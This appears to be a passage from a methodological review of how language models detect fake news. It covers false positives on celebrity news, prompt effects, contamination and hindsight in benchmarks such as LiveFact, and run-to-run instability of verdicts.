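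Tahmasebi and colleagues provide stronger support for Lai's conclusion, because their neutral rewrites of 792 genuine GossipCop articles left Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate almost unchanged. An emotional tone can make a model more likely to label an article fake, but removing the emotion from an ordinary GossipCop article evidently doesn't make that label less likely.

### Prompts meant to reduce the errors

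Lai compared the neutral prompt with four alternatives. The first adds a reminder that celebrity events can often be verified through public records, official statements and credible news sources. The second tells the model to identify the article's factual claims and judge only those. The third combines these two, and the fourth, the expert prompt, gives the model the role of a fact-checker specialising in entertainment journalism.

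In a pilot with 44 articles, GPT-5.2 labelled 33 as fake with the neutral prompt. The alternative prompts changed few of those labels.

| Prompt | Changed from fake to real, out of 33 | Changed from real to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about verification | 2 | 8 |
| Focus on claims | 0 | 3 |
| Both combined | 1 | 7 |
| Entertainment fact-checker | 3 | 7 |

The new prompts may not have caused the changes in the last column. The 44 articles were probably all ones that GPT-5.2 had already called fake in the main experiment, since 44 is about 15% of the 297 entertainment articles it flagged there, and Lai's DeepSeek pilot used about 15% of that model's false positives. If so, 11 of them switched to "real" when Lai ran the neutral prompt again, and most of the new false positives were borderline articles switching back to "fake".

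The reminder about verification was supposed to stop the model from treating private matters as impossible to check. It may have performed so badly because any mention of verification also makes the model give more weight to how little of a celebrity story it can confirm.

The fact-checker prompt worked best for DeepSeek in a pilot with 37 articles, so Lai tested it on all 249 of the model's false positives. Lai also reran the neutral prompt on them in the same session. This time DeepSeek labelled 94 of the 249 articles (37.8%) "real", even though the model, the prompt and the temperature of zero were unchanged. The fact-checker prompt corrected 77 (49.7%) of the 155 articles that DeepSeek still labelled fake under the neutral prompt.

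Lai describes this as reducing DeepSeek's false positives by about half. But since so many verdicts can change when the prompt stays the same, some of the 77 would probably have changed anyway. To find out how many, Lai would have needed to run the neutral prompt on the 155 articles once more. If 37.8% of them had changed again, that would be about 59 articles, and the new prompt would account for only 18 corrections, or 12% of the articles. The true number of chance changes is probably lower, because these articles had already been labelled fake twice and so were likely to be more stable. The prompt's effect is therefore probably between 12% and 50%.

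The experiment also leaves out the 1,172 genuine entertainment articles that DeepSeek had originally called real, so it cannot detect any new errors caused by the fact-checker prompt. With that prompt, DeepSeek might have labelled some of these articles fake, as it seems to do whenever it judges the same articles twice. Its overall false-positive rate with the new prompt is therefore unknown.

Lai checked whether the fact-checker prompt simply makes DeepSeek more lenient. On the 347 fake entertainment articles, recall was 51.3% with the neutral prompt and 53.9% with the fact-checker prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. A prompt that only encouraged the answer "real" should have lowered recall, so this result counts in the fact-checker prompt's favour. However, recall would also stay about the same if the prompt had little effect and most of the corrections came from DeepSeek's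 instability.

### The reasons the models gave

Each verdict came with a one-sentence rationale, and Lai read the rationales for 85 false positives on entertainment news. DeepSeek made 60 of these errors, and the fact-checker prompt corrected half of them. The other 25 were GPT-5.2 errors that persisted.

In 29 cases (34%), the model treated a claim about someone's private life as suspicious because it was hard to verify. These stories were typically about romances, family tensions or health. In 21 cases (25%), the model seemed to treat entertainment journalism itself as unreliable. Six rationales showed both patterns, and the remaining 29 showed neither clearly.

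The objection about private lives is partly valid when a model can't look anything up, because nobody can confirm from an article's text alone that two actors are on holiday together. But the same is true of many hard-news stories, and being unable to confirm a report is not a reason to call it false. Lai points out that private events often leave evidence in court filings, interviews and statements from representatives. One of the study's entertainment examples, "Brooke Burke Files for Divorce from David Charvet After Six Years", reports a court filing, so it involves the courts as much as the news of Rose McGowan's arrest warrant does.

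One person coded the reasons, with help from keywords, on a convenience sample of articles, and Lai presents the proportions only as suggestive. A bigger limitation is the lack of a comparison group, because Lai didn't code the reasons for the 74 errors that DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 made on hard news. If "this cannot be verified" turned up just as often there, it would be a general justification for "fake" verdicts rather than one specific to news about private life. Forcing the models to choose between "real" and "fake" may also have turned some "cannot tell" judgements into "fake" answers.

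### Beyond GossipCop

Nobody appears to have repeated Lai's comparison on another dataset or in another language. Other studies compare entertainment with political news, but they mostly report overall scores.

In the tests in *ZoFia*, FactAgent, which follows a fact-checker's workflow, ran on DeepSeek-V3. Its accuracy was 80.6% on PolitiFact and 73.8% on GossipCop, and its F1 fell from 70.1 to 56.2. Two detectors that don't use LLMs and had only a few training examples fell further, from 58–66% accuracy on PolitiFact to 41–43% on GossipCop. Entertainment news looks harder in these results, but the lower scores could come from missed fakes as easily as from genuine stories labelled as fake. The two datasets also differ in how their creators found the articles and in how many of them are fake.

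In the Pisa study, Qwen3-32B did about as well on the separate Celebrity dataset as on PolitiFact. This is evidence against a general weakness on entertainment news, although false-positive rates can differ widely even when accuracy is equal.

Most research on transfer between genres is about trained classifiers. In the Pisa study, DeBERTa did much worse on celebrity gossip when it was trained only on other datasets, most of them about politics or public affairs. One possible reason is that, in the data Wan and colleagues used, a negative tone was a strong sign of fake news among political articles but not among celebrity ones. Lai's models had no labelled training examples of political or celebrity news, so any patterns they associate with celebrity news come from their general training.

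How often models miss fakes can also vary by subject. *Many Ways to Be Fake* covered eight topics, including entertainment, but didn't single out entertainment as one of the difficult ones. The two strongest models had their worst or near-worst results on Covid-19 and public health, and Gemini 3 Flash also did relatively poorly on politics and policy.

### Do the models look down on entertainment news?

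Lai suggests that some models reproduce a ranking from journalism, in which hard news has the most authority and entertainment much less. The ranking certainly exists in journalism. For *The struggle for authority and legitimacy*, Banjac and Hanusch (2022) interviewed 48 political and lifestyle journalists in South Africa and found that both groups sometimes reinforced the boundary between their fields and sometimes challenged it. The ranking is also gendered. Lehman-Wilzig and Seletzky cite research in which editors gave "important" hard news to men and stories about fashion, children or human interest to women.

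A model trained on large amounts of journalism, and on people's opinions of it, could plausibly learn this. Models' ratings of outlets offer a parallel. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared LLM ratings with NewsGuard's and found that the models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centre and left-leaning ones as reliable. A model's general associations with a class of publishers can therefore lead it to misjudge particular ones.

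But the ranking Tuchman described is about importance, not accuracy. The journalists she studied considered the cheerful bus driver a minor story, though they didn't doubt that it was true. A model that labels such stories fake because they are trivial must also associate entertainment reporting with lower accuracy.

That expectation might be partly correct. Celebrity rumours are often false, which is why sites like GossipCop checked them. A model that leans towards labelling gossip as fake will mislabel more true gossip, but it should also catch more false gossip. Comparing recall on fake entertainment news with recall on fake hard news would test this, but Lai reports only the first. Even if this leaning made the model more accurate overall, it would still be unfair to celebrity reporters whose stories are true.

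Lai counts the difference between models as further evidence, arguing that it shows the assumptions about journalism are contingent. The difference would be just as consistent with models that rate gossip as equally doubtful but have different thresholds for answering "fake".

A simpler explanation is that the models have learned less about minor stories. The death of Prince and the Oscars envelope mix-up were covered widely, while a couple's trip to the Maldives probably got a few short articles. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones.

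A gap in a model's memory leads to a false positive only if the model treats unfamiliar stories as fake. A Llama model did something similar with a website in an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, giving it a low credibility rating because it couldn't find any information about it. The rating happened to be right, but the same reasoning would give any small, honest site a low rating. The model didn't apply this reasoning consistently, and rated another website "medium" after wrongly guessing that it belonged to a local newspaper.

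Weak memory of the stories fits Lai's results quite well. It would explain why the rationales so often mention verification, and why rewriting the stories in a more sober style didn't help, especially since the rewriting removed many of the names. It could also explain the differences between models, if Claude and Gemini either remember more of the stories or tend to answer "real" when they remember nothing. Lai's study didn't measure how widely each story was covered, so it can't separate weak memory from distrust of the genre. Comparing gossip and hard news with similar amounts of coverage would help to do so.

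The remaining possible explanation is errors in GossipCop's labels, since many of its articles seem to be labelled "real" because of their publisher, not because anyone checked them. A reputable site can publish a false report that "a source close to the couple" expects a wedding. If such errors are more common in gossip than in hard news, some of the false positives are articles that the model correctly called fake.

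They are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Suppose DeepSeek's true false-positive rate were 7.4% for both kinds of news, and that it caught 51.3% of false stories, as it did in Lai's recall test. For it to flag 17.5% of the entertainment articles, a share *x* of them would have to be false, where

0.074 × (1 − *x*) + 0.513 × *x* = 0.175.

This gives *x* = 0.23, so almost a quarter of the supposedly genuine entertainment articles would have to be false. Even if DeepSeek detected every false story, the share would still have to be 11%. If 5% of the articles were false, that would add about two percentage points to DeepSeek's false-positive rate, or roughly a fifth of the gap. A fact-checker could get a better estimate by starting with the 135 entertainment articles that both DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 labelled fake.

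## Remembered stories and information from after the event

A person who asks a model about this morning's news wants a verdict before anyone knows the outcome, but researchers mostly test models on old news whose outcome is already public. For example, GossipCop's articles date from 2018 or earlier, while the four models Lai tested came out in 2025 and 2026. A model can do well on such a test using only information that came out after the articles were published.

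Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, describe two ways that hindsight can enter a test. The model's training data may include how the story ended, or a search may return pages published after the claim. Their example is the claim that the Covid-19 virus was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim until 27 May 2021, by which time the available information had changed and the idea of a laboratory leak had started to attract serious attention.

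Suppose a test includes a post from 2020 that makes this claim. The training data of a model trained in 2025 probably covers the whole dispute, and a search today would return articles from every stage of it. A fact-checker in 2020 didn't have the later information. Even that information doesn't always settle whether a claim is true. Facebook's change of policy meant only that the question was open, so a label of "true" or "false" would need a date attached.

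Contamination means that a model's training text contains the test items or their answers. Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, use a broader definition that includes related background. They report that contamination raised scores in conventional fake-news tests by up to 23%. They also point out that contamination is a problem only for evaluation. A model that remembers the debunking of a 2016 hoax can help someone who asks about it, but that memory doesn't help with new hoaxes.

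### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tested for memory with AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers have rated. They gave 2,554 of these claims to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and asked it to answer "true" or "false" from its own knowledge. A program then replaced dates and the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders, and the model judged the claims again.

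| Measure | With names | Names masked | Always answering "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall on true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall on false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

With the names masked, the number of true claims the model recognised fell from about 345 of 819 to about 107. Accuracy fell by only three points because the model also caught more of the false claims, which make up 68% of the set. Its accuracy was then about what it would have got by rejecting every claim.

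Qwen3-14B's false-positive rate, the share of true claims it rejected, rose from 58% with the names to 87% without them. These rates aren't comparable with Lai's because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that sound doubtful, but they show that a model without evidence can readily reject true claims.

### Memory or meaning?

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to memory, but their own examples suggest another explanation, which is that masking can change a claim's meaning. One true claim is that Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight Covid-19. The masking program mislabeled the disease as a person, so the model received a claim that a country had developed a vaccine to fight "[PERSON_1]". The model's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which is reasonable because the masked claim no longer made sense.

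The other example is the claim that the American rapper Kanye West was running for president in 2020. Without the names, it becomes a claim that some rapper is running for president of some country. Most claims of that form are false, so a careful human reader would probably reject it too. Masking stops the model from using whatever it learned about West's campaign, but it also hides that the claim is about West.

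Lu and Setiawan anticipated this objection and ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an early language model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. That text couldn't include the outcomes of those claims, so any drop would have to come from the loss of meaning. But the model's recall on true claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69. Recall for phi-4, a second modern model, fell from 0.28 to 0.04, following the same pattern as Qwen3-14B.

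GPT-2-XL is a poor control, however, because it could barely do the task. With the names visible, it labeled 39% of the true claims and about 29% of the false ones as true. It understood so little of the claims that hiding the names could not have reduced its understanding much. A fairer comparison would use a model as capable as Qwen3-14B but with an earlier knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little or no training text. Testing Qwen3-14B on claims from after its cutoff would also work.

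Lu and Setiawan's other check compares true and false claims. Masking lowered Qwen3-14B's probability for "true" by 0.279 on true claims and only 0.089 on false ones, whereas they argue that a general drift towards "false" would have affected both equally. But the model already rejected most of the false claims, so its probabilities there had less room to fall. The difference is much smaller in relative terms. The share of claims it called true fell by 69% among true claims and 59% among false ones, which looks more like a general drift.

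Memory must still play some part, since a model given no evidence can hardly know otherwise that West ran for president. The experiment shows that verdicts depend heavily on names, but it doesn't show how much of that dependence comes from remembering outcomes.

### Training a detector to ignore the outcome

Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove hindsight from a detector. They converted Qwen3-14B's internal response to each claim and its evidence into a short list of numbers, *R*, and trained a small classifier on it. The training was meant to maximise

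*I*(*R*; *Y* | *X*) − λ × *I*(*R*; *K* | *E*).

The first term measures how much *R* reveals about the correct label *Y*, given the claim *X*. The second measures how much *R* reveals about *K*, a summary of how events turned out, beyond what the evidence *E* already shows. The setting λ determines how heavily training penalises the second.

Raising λ mostly just made the detector worse. Shortening *R* from eight numbers to two worked better, cutting the measured leakage from 0.168 to 0.046 while macro-F1 fell only from 0.607 to 0.577. Leakage here means how much better the outcome summary can be predicted from *R* and the evidence together than from the evidence alone. Some leakage is unavoidable because 41% of the summaries contained verdict words or negations, despite instructions to leave them out, and any detector that gets the label right will reveal something about such a summary.

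### Evidence from after the claim

The same study measured the effect of evidence published after a claim. AVeriTeC comes with web pages for each claim but not their publication dates, so Lu and Setiawan recovered dates from web addresses, page data and archive copies. After removing pages from fact-checking sites, which might state the verdict, they gave Qwen3-14B up to five passages per claim, either from all the remaining pages or only from those they could date to before the claim.

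| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy with all evidence | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

For the claims in the top row, the restricted version of the test gave the model no evidence, so the 9.0 points measure the value of having any evidence. Only the 3.1 points measure hindsight in the strict sense, because they come from comparing earlier evidence with a mixture of earlier and later evidence.

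The paper's introduction describes 3.1 of the 6.3 points as strict hindsight, but the 3.1 applies to fewer than half of the claims. Weighted by the number of claims, the top row contributes 4.9 points to the overall gap and the second row 1.4. Even the 3.1 is an upper limit, because the filter also removed pages that nobody could date. Of the passages in the unrestricted version, only 7.7% had a reliable date after the claim. Another 40.1% had only a later archive copy, which doesn't show when the page first appeared, and 20.2% had no date.

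On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, which contains claims about numbers, the gap was 0.05 points. The model received almost no later evidence in this test, so the small gap doesn't show that such evidence has little effect on it. About 91% of the passages passed the date filter, and for 70% of the claims the model received the same passages in both versions. How much later evidence inflates a score depends on how the researchers collected that evidence, so a correction calculated on one dataset doesn't automatically apply to another.

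Restricting a live search by date may not solve the problem either. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study which found that search engines' date filters still return pages from after the chosen date.

### LiveFact's monthly tests

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids old news with a new test each month. The first edition covers 737 events that appeared in the "World" section of Google News in November 2025. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, so its training text should contain nothing about how these events turned out.

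Each event has three sets of search results with different cutoffs for publication date: three days before the headline date, the headline date itself, and three days after it. There are about 34 items per event, but for copyright reasons each consists only of a headline, a source and a date. The models also got a short description of the people and places involved.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about the events, about six per event, split almost evenly between "real", "fake" and "ambiguous". The researchers then reviewed every claim in at least three rounds. A later edition, *livefact 2026 02*, includes claims about a restored angel in a Rome church that resembled the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. In the real claims, someone painted over it after an outcry. In one of the fake claims, the restorer is under arrest and faces ten years in prison. In the ambiguous ones, the restorer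 intended the likeness as a political statement, which may be true but is hard to establish.

LiveFact scores answers in two modes. In classification mode, each claim has one permanent label, while in inference mode the label depends on the evidence available at the time. If a claim later proves true but nobody could have known that three days before the event, the correct answer in inference mode at that point is "ambiguous". According to the paper's formulas, the model answers only once for each set of evidence, and the two modes compare that answer with different labels.

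Three days before the event, 3,698 of the 4,392 claims count as ambiguous in inference mode. The number drops to 1,598 on the day of the event and 1,489 three days later. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models. The last row shows the accuracy of a detector that always answers "ambiguous", calculated from the label counts.

| Model | Classification: 3 days before | On the day | 3 days after | Inference: 3 days before | On the day | 3 days after |
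|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 62.2 | 78.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |

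Most of the improvement came between three days before the event and the day of the event. Another three days of headlines added less than three points for any of these models.

### Knowing when to say "ambiguous"

The abstract reports tests of 22 models, 18 of which appear in the main comparison. Qwen3-235B came first with 72.4%. That figure averages accuracy and macro-F1 in both modes at all three times (12 scores in total), so it isn't the share of claims the model got right.

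The average also rewards guessing. Three days before the event, a model that judged the evidence perfectly would score 100% in inference mode but only about 49% in classification mode, because the permanent labels of most real and fake claims were not yet knowable. gpt-oss-120b scored 55.8%, which was possible only if it guessed some outcomes correctly. Xu and colleagues warn that a high score here may come from guessing based on how plausible a claim sounds, yet they include it in the average. GPT-5.2 guessed less and had a slightly lower average, 71.5%.

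One measure of a model's awareness of uncertainty subtracts the model's classification accuracy from its inference accuracy three days before the event. Llama-3.1-8B did best by this measure, with a gap of 38 points. But a detector that always answered "ambiguous" would have a gap of almost 51 points, and in inference mode it would be more accurate at that stage than any of the 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B classified only half the claims correctly once the evidence was available, so its apparent caution may partly be a tendency to answer "ambiguous".

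Macro-F1 is a better guide here, because always answering "ambiguous" would score only about 30%. GPT-5.2 had the highest macro-F1 of the 18 models at that stage, 64.2%, and it also did well later. Llama-3.3-70B gave definite verdicts on most claims before there was enough evidence for them, and got only 23.7% right in inference mode.

On the day of the event, GPT-5.2 rejected 83% of the 1,390 fake claims and called only three of them real. It labelled 147 "ambiguous" and gave an empty reply to 83. Xu and colleagues attribute the empty replies to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects.

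Xu and colleagues describe the 147 "ambiguous" answers as excessive caution, but their example is debatable. The claim was that a senior American diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2's answer was that the coverage did not clearly support this. Xu and colleagues say the evidence contradicted the claim, but the model had only headlines, which can hardly rule out a private demand. By LiveFact's own standard for evidence, "ambiguous" seems a reasonable answer.

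### Claims written by a model

Testing on new events keeps a model from recalling the answer, but a detector can still use shortcuts in the wording. Xu and colleagues had o4-mini write the ambiguous claims using techniques such as stating a public figure's private motive as fact. In the January 2026 edition, *livefact 2026 01*, ten ambiguous claims about five news reports all concern someone's intentions, often with phrases such as "specifically intended" or "deliberately". A detector could learn to answer "ambiguous" whenever a claim contained such a phrase, without using the evidence.

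Some of the fake claims also contain outdated details that reveal they are fake. One in the January edition refers to Keir Starmer's plans to rejoin the EU single market "by 2025", a year that was already over. Another, in the February edition, quotes Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, though he had left office in May 2025. The model that wrote this claim probably relied on outdated knowledge, and a detector with a later training cutoff could reject the claim for that error alone.

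The claims also overlap. The two real claims about the Rome angel are almost identical, so a model that gets one right will probably get the other right. Because each event has six related claims, the results are less precise than they would be with 4,392 independent claims. People who invent fake news don't follow o4-mini's instructions, so success on these claims may not carry over to human-made rumours.

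### Swapping the names

To check for contamination, LiveFact replaces names with invented ones. "Trump" might become "Wannetta" in the claim, the background and the headlines. This is a fairer test than masking names with placeholders, because the sentences still make sense and the evidence still supports the same verdict. A model that reasons from the evidence should give the same answer, but one that relies on what it remembers about Trump may not.

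Xu and colleagues combine two numbers. The overturn rate is the share of verdicts that change after the swap, and Δ is the drop in score:

SSA factor = Δ × overturn rate × 100,

with both numbers written as fractions. SSA stands for Semantic Sensitivity Amplifier, a method from an earlier paper, *SSA* (2025). In that paper's tests on nine models, the factor rose almost in step with the amount of contamination the researchers had added.

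LiveFact deliberately trained Qwen3-30B on the test answers. The model's accuracy on the evidence from three days after the event rose from 77.0% to 99.9%, then fell to 84.8% when the names were swapped. Across all the scores, the average drop was 15.24 points and the overturn rate was 33.99%, which gives a factor of 0.1524 × 0.3399 × 100 = 5.18, compared with 0.08 for the original model.

That last figure can't be right. It is based on only 1.53% of the original model's verdicts changing, but the model's accuracy moved by at least five points at every stage, and accuracy can't shift by more than the share of verdicts that change. The accuracy scores imply that at least 9% of its verdicts changed on average. That would put the factor at about 0.5 or more, still far below 5.18, so the test does separate the two models, but less sharply than the paper reports.

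But swapping names doesn't remove contamination. The model trained on the answers still scored 84.8% on the swapped claims, compared with 71.4% for the original model, presumably because it remembered the rest of the wording. Multiplying the two numbers can also hide changes in the verdicts. If a swap corrects as many verdicts as it spoils, Δ and the factor are both zero, even if half of the verdicts have changed.

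### New tests grow old

Xu and colleagues ran eight open models on a December 2025 edition of LiveFact, with 4,222 claims, and most scored about the same as on the November edition. Qwen3-235B's average went from 72.4% to 71.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 61.5% to 66.8%, so a difference of a few points between two models in a single month may not mean much. Both months were new to the models, so the similar scores don't show whether the models rely on remembered stories.

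Xu and colleagues planned monthly updates to LiveFact, but the latest edition in their public collection appears to be from February 2026. The events of November 2025 are now more than a year old, and newer models may well have been trained on reports about them. The later editions are also online with their labels, so the answers could end up in training data. Anyone who uses LiveFact to test a model from late 2026 should first check the model's training cutoff.

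Another approach is to collect a model's verdicts before anyone knows the answer. Xu and Yan's framework takes current claims from the web, records the model's verdicts and labels the claims several days later, once fact-checkers agree. When the model gives its verdict, neither it nor its search results can contain the fact-checkers' ruling. This method misses most claims because fact-checkers never get to them, and celebrity rumours may be among the least likely to be checked.

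LiveFact is also mostly based on English-language world news. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark that researchers can refresh, with 15,992 claims in five languages.

### Have models seen FakeNewsNet?

FakeNewsNet, a dataset from Shu and colleagues, has been public since 2018. Its labelled titles are on GitHub, where another account also seems to host a copy of the dataset. Material like this does get into training data. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), researchers found test sets of several benchmarks, taken from GitHub, in C4, a large collection of web text used to train several models.

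Any claim about whether a particular model's training data includes FakeNewsNet's files is an inference. Xu and colleagues write that modern LLMs have "likely seen" LIAR and FakeNewsNet, but they didn't measure this. The companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret, and no one seems to have published a count for FakeNewsNet even for models with open data.

Such a count would be possible. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) searched the public training data of an open model family, OLMo, for 13-word sequences from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They found the source passages for 72% of the items in one test, but only 1% to 4% of the sentences that people had written specially for the tests.

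The same may be true of FakeNewsNet. A model's training data could include a GossipCop article from the website that published it, and perhaps other coverage of the same story, without the dataset's label. Training on the article alone would make the text familiar without showing whether it was true. Later coverage might show how the story ended. The labels, including any wrong ones, would come only from the dataset files or a copy of them.

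For closed models, researchers have to look for signs of memory in the answers. They can hide a word and have the model guess it, or check whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. These methods are not very reliable. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls methods that don't search the training data ineffective for accurate detection. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) found that three of the eight assumptions it tested did not hold in every setting. A celebrity story full of stock phrases, for example, might be highly predictable to a model that had never been trained on it.

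The scores on GossipCop are evidence against widespread memorisation of the labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected only about half of the fake entertainment articles in Lai's test, and a model that had memorised the labels and used them should do much better. The scores don't rule out exposure to the labels, since a model may not retain something that appeared only once in its training data, or memorisation of the stories themselves, which could make well-known articles easier to judge than obscure ones.

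Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between exposure to the source texts and how well the models coped when some of the words were missing. Shortcuts in the wording explained the results better. However, they tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another, and memory is less useful for that than for judging news, where a model may already know, for example, that a couple really did divorce. Even so, the finding is a reason not to attribute every suspiciously good score to memory.

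The mislabelled articles in GossipCop can be used to look for memorised labels. The dataset wrongly labels some genuine articles fake, including the report of celebrities' reactions to the New York attack. If a model calls these articles fake more often than similar genuine articles with correct labels, it may have memorised the labels. The comparison is needed because models also mistake genuine articles for fake ones without having memorised their labels.

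To test the effect of remembered stories, someone could repeat Lai's comparison using entertainment and hard news that was published after each model's cutoff and later confirmed by reporters or fact-checkers. If the gap shrank because false positives on hard news rose, memory had probably been helping the models recognise the bigger stories in GossipCop. If the gap stayed at about ten points for DeepSeek, distrust of celebrity journalism would seem a more likely explanation.

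## Prompt wording, named sources and repeated runs

Here, a detector is reliable if it gives an article the same verdict whenever nothing relevant has changed. A reliable detector may still be inaccurate.

Researchers can test how stable a model's verdicts are by rerunning the same prompt, rewording it, or crediting the same text to a different author or outlet. If the verdict changes between identical runs, the change is noise. If it changes between two wordings that mean the same thing, that is a fault. A change after renaming the source may be correct, because who published a story can be evidence about whether it is true. Tests of wording and source also need plain reruns to show how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

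### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score *z* for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. Suppose the only candidate tokens are "real", with a score of 2, and "fake", with a score of 1. The probability of "real" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. The formula doesn't work at zero, so by convention the program takes the token with the highest score.

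This would always give the same answer if the scores never changed, but they can differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right. Companies that offer models through an API, which lets other programs send prompts, process many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch can change the order of the additions.

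Such tiny differences change which token the model picks only when the top two are almost equally likely. But a single different token changes the text the model continues from, so a model that reasons at length before its verdict has many chances to reach a different one. Companies may also update a model or its software between runs, and some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

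At temperature zero, a model can give a steady answer even when its confidence is low. If "fake" has a probability of 51%, the model will answer "fake" nearly every time. Repeated runs at a temperature of 1 would show the near tie.

### How often the answer changes

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three open models about the credibility and political slant of 47 American and German news outlets. They ran every prompt ten times at temperature zero to measure how consistent the replies were. On average, 98% of Mixtral-8x7B's replies matched its most common reply to the same prompt. The figure was 95% for Llama-3.3-70B and 87% for gpt-oss-120b, the only reasoning model of the three. Refusals explain little of gpt-oss-120b's lower figure, because only 68 of its roughly 7,500 replies ended up without a label.

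Matching the most common reply is a generous measure of consistency. If nine out of ten replies agree, the score is 90%, but two of those replies picked at random will differ 20% of the time. The models were choosing among several grades, though, and a choice between "real" and "fake" might be steadier.

In Lai's rerun, 37.8% of DeepSeek's false positives changed to "real". The rerun covered only articles that DeepSeek had already called fake, so the share of verdicts that change across all articles is likely to be lower.

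One remedy is to run the prompt several times and take the majority verdict. If a genuine article is labelled "fake" in 30% of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs would call it fake only 16% of the time. But if it gets that label in 70% of runs, voting raises the error rate to 84%. Voting makes verdicts steadier, but it makes them more accurate only when the model labels the article correctly in more than half of single runs.

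### Asking the same question differently

As Lai recounts, Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that changes to a prompt's formatting, such as a different line break or a colon, can cause large swings in a model's performance even though the meaning stays the same. The survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) describes the same problem in veracity detection, where small changes in wording, structure or the choice of examples can lead to substantially different verdicts on the same claim.

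*Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* (2023) contains three typical prompt wordings. One is an instruction to "detect fake news", another gives the model the role of an annotator filling in a blank, and the third is a shorter version of the first. All three use 1 for true and 0 for false, so comparing them would not show whether a model tends to output 1 regardless of the news item.

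Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran five large experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things were. The order and labels of the options both affected the answers. Telling the models that both were random did not help.

*Leveraging LLMs for Identifying types of Misinformation on Reddit*, by Ramesh, Gursale and colleagues, looks for the same effect in a task closer to news. Three small open models sorted Reddit posts into true, satirical, misleading and "imposter" content (posts by bots). The researchers listed the four labels in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied with the order. Llama and Gemma gave more weight to the labels at the beginning and end of the list, while Mistral, the least affected, gave more to those in the middle.

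The type of prompt also made a large difference to accuracy, though not the same difference for every model. Guessing would score about 0.25.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Few-shot | 0.53 | not reported | 0.38 |

Ramesh and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting, but only Llama's results support that. Step-by-step reasoning helped two of the models and pushed Mistral below chance.

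They also asked about each label separately to avoid the effect of order. Llama's accuracy appeared to rise to 0.91 for true posts and 0.96 for misleading ones, but all three models scored zero for imposter posts. These figures must cover only the posts that belong to each category, because a model that never answered "imposter" would have scored about 0.75 across all the posts. A model that said yes to everything would therefore get a perfect score, so Llama's higher accuracy is not evidence that separate questions work better.

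Researchers could check whether the order of the options in a real-or-fake prompt affects the verdict by asking half the time whether an article is "fake or real". The order of the labelled examples in a few-shot prompt can also matter, for instance if the model tends to choose the label that appeared last. To measure this effect, researchers can shuffle the examples, count the verdicts that change, and subtract the number that change when the prompt is rerun with the examples in the same order.

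Wenzel Neves and colleagues found a much smaller effect of wording. "Rate the news outlet" and "Please give me your opinion on the news outlet" led to about equally accurate ratings, and switching between English and German made little difference. But they compared the size of the errors under each wording, not whether each outlet kept its rating, so the prompts could still have disagreed about many outlets.

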